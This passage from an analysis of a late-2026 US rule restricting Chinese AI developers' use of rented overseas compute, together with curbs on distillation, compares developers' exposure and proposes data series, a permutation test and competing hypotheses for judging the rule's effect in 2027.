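
The November rule offers a better test than the earlier ones because it affects some Chinese developers much more than others. An analyst can compare developers that share a government, a home market and access to the same published research. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to study a 2018 US campaign that discouraged research with China. It compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the quality of the first group's publications fell.

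| Developer | Exposure to the rule on renting | Exposure to distillation curbs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | High: it prefers overseas providers for training | High |
| MiniMax | High, according to JPMorgan | High |
| Z.ai | Medium: it has little money but already works with Huawei | High |
| Alibaba | Disputed: it trains abroad but has stockpiles and its own chips | High |
| ByteDance | Disputed: it rents heavily abroad but has stockpiles | Low, if it keeps its promise not to distill |
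| Tencent | Medium: it expects slower training but has stockpiles | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Low: it already works with Huawei | High |

Bank analysts quoted in The Business Times' *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* expect the rule to hurt Alibaba less than MiniMax. JPMorgan cites Alibaba's overseas AI sales, which make up less than a tenth of its cloud revenue. That small share suggests little damage to Alibaba's sales, but it doesn't show where the company trains its models. Nomura expects independent laboratories to have the most trouble, with the possible exception of DeepSeek.

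Moonshot and DeepSeek are useful to compare because Anthropic accuses both of distilling, but they differ in how much they depend on rented chips. If ByteDance really doesn't distill, a slowdown there is more likely to come from a lack of chips. The type of release that slows can also help identify the cause. Kyle Chan told VOA that curbs on distillation would first slow the smaller updates between flagship models, while limits on rented compute would mostly affect the long initial training of the flagships.

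Other restrictions tightened at the same time. Nvidia says it is no longer shipping H200s to China, and it reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending servers to four South-East Asian countries. It also announced on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track its chips' locations, according to Hindustan Times. To separate the effect of the rule on renting from the effects of these changes, you need to know how much each developer depended on rented chips.

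Some data will be hard to reconstruct later, so analysts should begin recording these series before the February deadline:

- Each developer's scores on hard tests, including private ones, and a written forecast of its 2027 scores based only on results up to 16 November 2026.
- The dates when developers finish and release models, with flagships and smaller updates listed separately, and the chips they used for training.
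- Rented compute: the use of the data centres in Johor and Batam, licences granted by BIS, new leases in Europe, Japan and the United States, and the price of renting an Nvidia chip in China.
- Monthly trade in chips and servers, and the capital spending and cloud growth of Alibaba and Tencent.
- The amount of distillation that American companies detect.

Public lists of large computing sites can't replace the third series. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers only 10 to 20% of Chinese AI computing performance.

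Release dates provide a rough baseline. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would be due around January 2027. A source expects K4 around the middle of that year if the company loses its overseas chips. Tencent released a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average in 2026, according to the Chinese news site iFeng. But companies choose their models' names, and Moonshot could call a small update K4. Analysts should therefore record when a developer's models reach a particular score, as well as when it releases a new version.

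The effect on China's best model will probably be too small to detect in 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate is a little over two months of capability by the end of 2028, and the uncertainty in a model's score is often larger than that. The effect on a single developer could be much larger. If Moonshot lost three-quarters of its compute, the basic formula gives a delay of about six months, assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

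An analyst can pick three highly exposed developers and three less exposed ones in advance, then rank all six by how far they fall short of their forecasts. If exposure made no difference, the exposed developers would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of taking the three worst places. This is a permutation test, which Albertson and colleagues also used for small groups of firms. If even one less exposed developer ranks among the worst three, the probability of a result at least that extreme is 10% or more. Exposed developers also tend to be poorer, so the analyst should check whether they were already falling behind before November.

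The main hypotheses make different predictions for 2027:

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule slows development by removing compute | Rented compute falls after February, and exposed developers miss their forecasts, mainly with flagships | Moonshot loses most of its rented chips but its new flagship still meets the forecast |
| Companies find replacement chips | Rentals move to other countries, and total compute stays close to earlier forecasts | Chinese rental prices jump and total compute falls well below forecasts |
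| Better methods make up for missing chips | Exposed developers lose compute but improve as fast as before | Exposed developers fall behind similar ones that kept their chips |
| Distillation curbs cause most of the delay | Heavy distillers slow down before February, whatever chips they have, starting with smaller updates | ByteDance slows as much as Moonshot, while DeepSeek stays on course |
| The rule speeds up Chinese chipmaking | Chinese chip output exceeds forecasts from before November, and developers train leading models entirely on Chinese chips | Output stays at or below those forecasts, or long training runs keep failing |

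More than one of these hypotheses can be true. A developer might replace half of its lost chips and make up for some of the rest with better methods. If Moonshot's next flagship model arrives on time, you can't tell whether chips matter less than people thought or Moonshot found more of them unless you measure its compute.

Chinese models released by early 2027 will be a weak test of the new rule, because their developers will have done most of the training before the February deadline. The first flagships trained mainly under the rule should appear in the second half of 2027. A Chinese model may match Claude Fable 5 before then. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and the usual lag of five to eight months would put a match between November 2026 and February 2027. Elon Musk predicted a match for early 2027, and Z.ai's head, Tang Jie, replied that it would come sooner. If either is right, critics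 of the controls will probably cite that model as proof that the rule failed.
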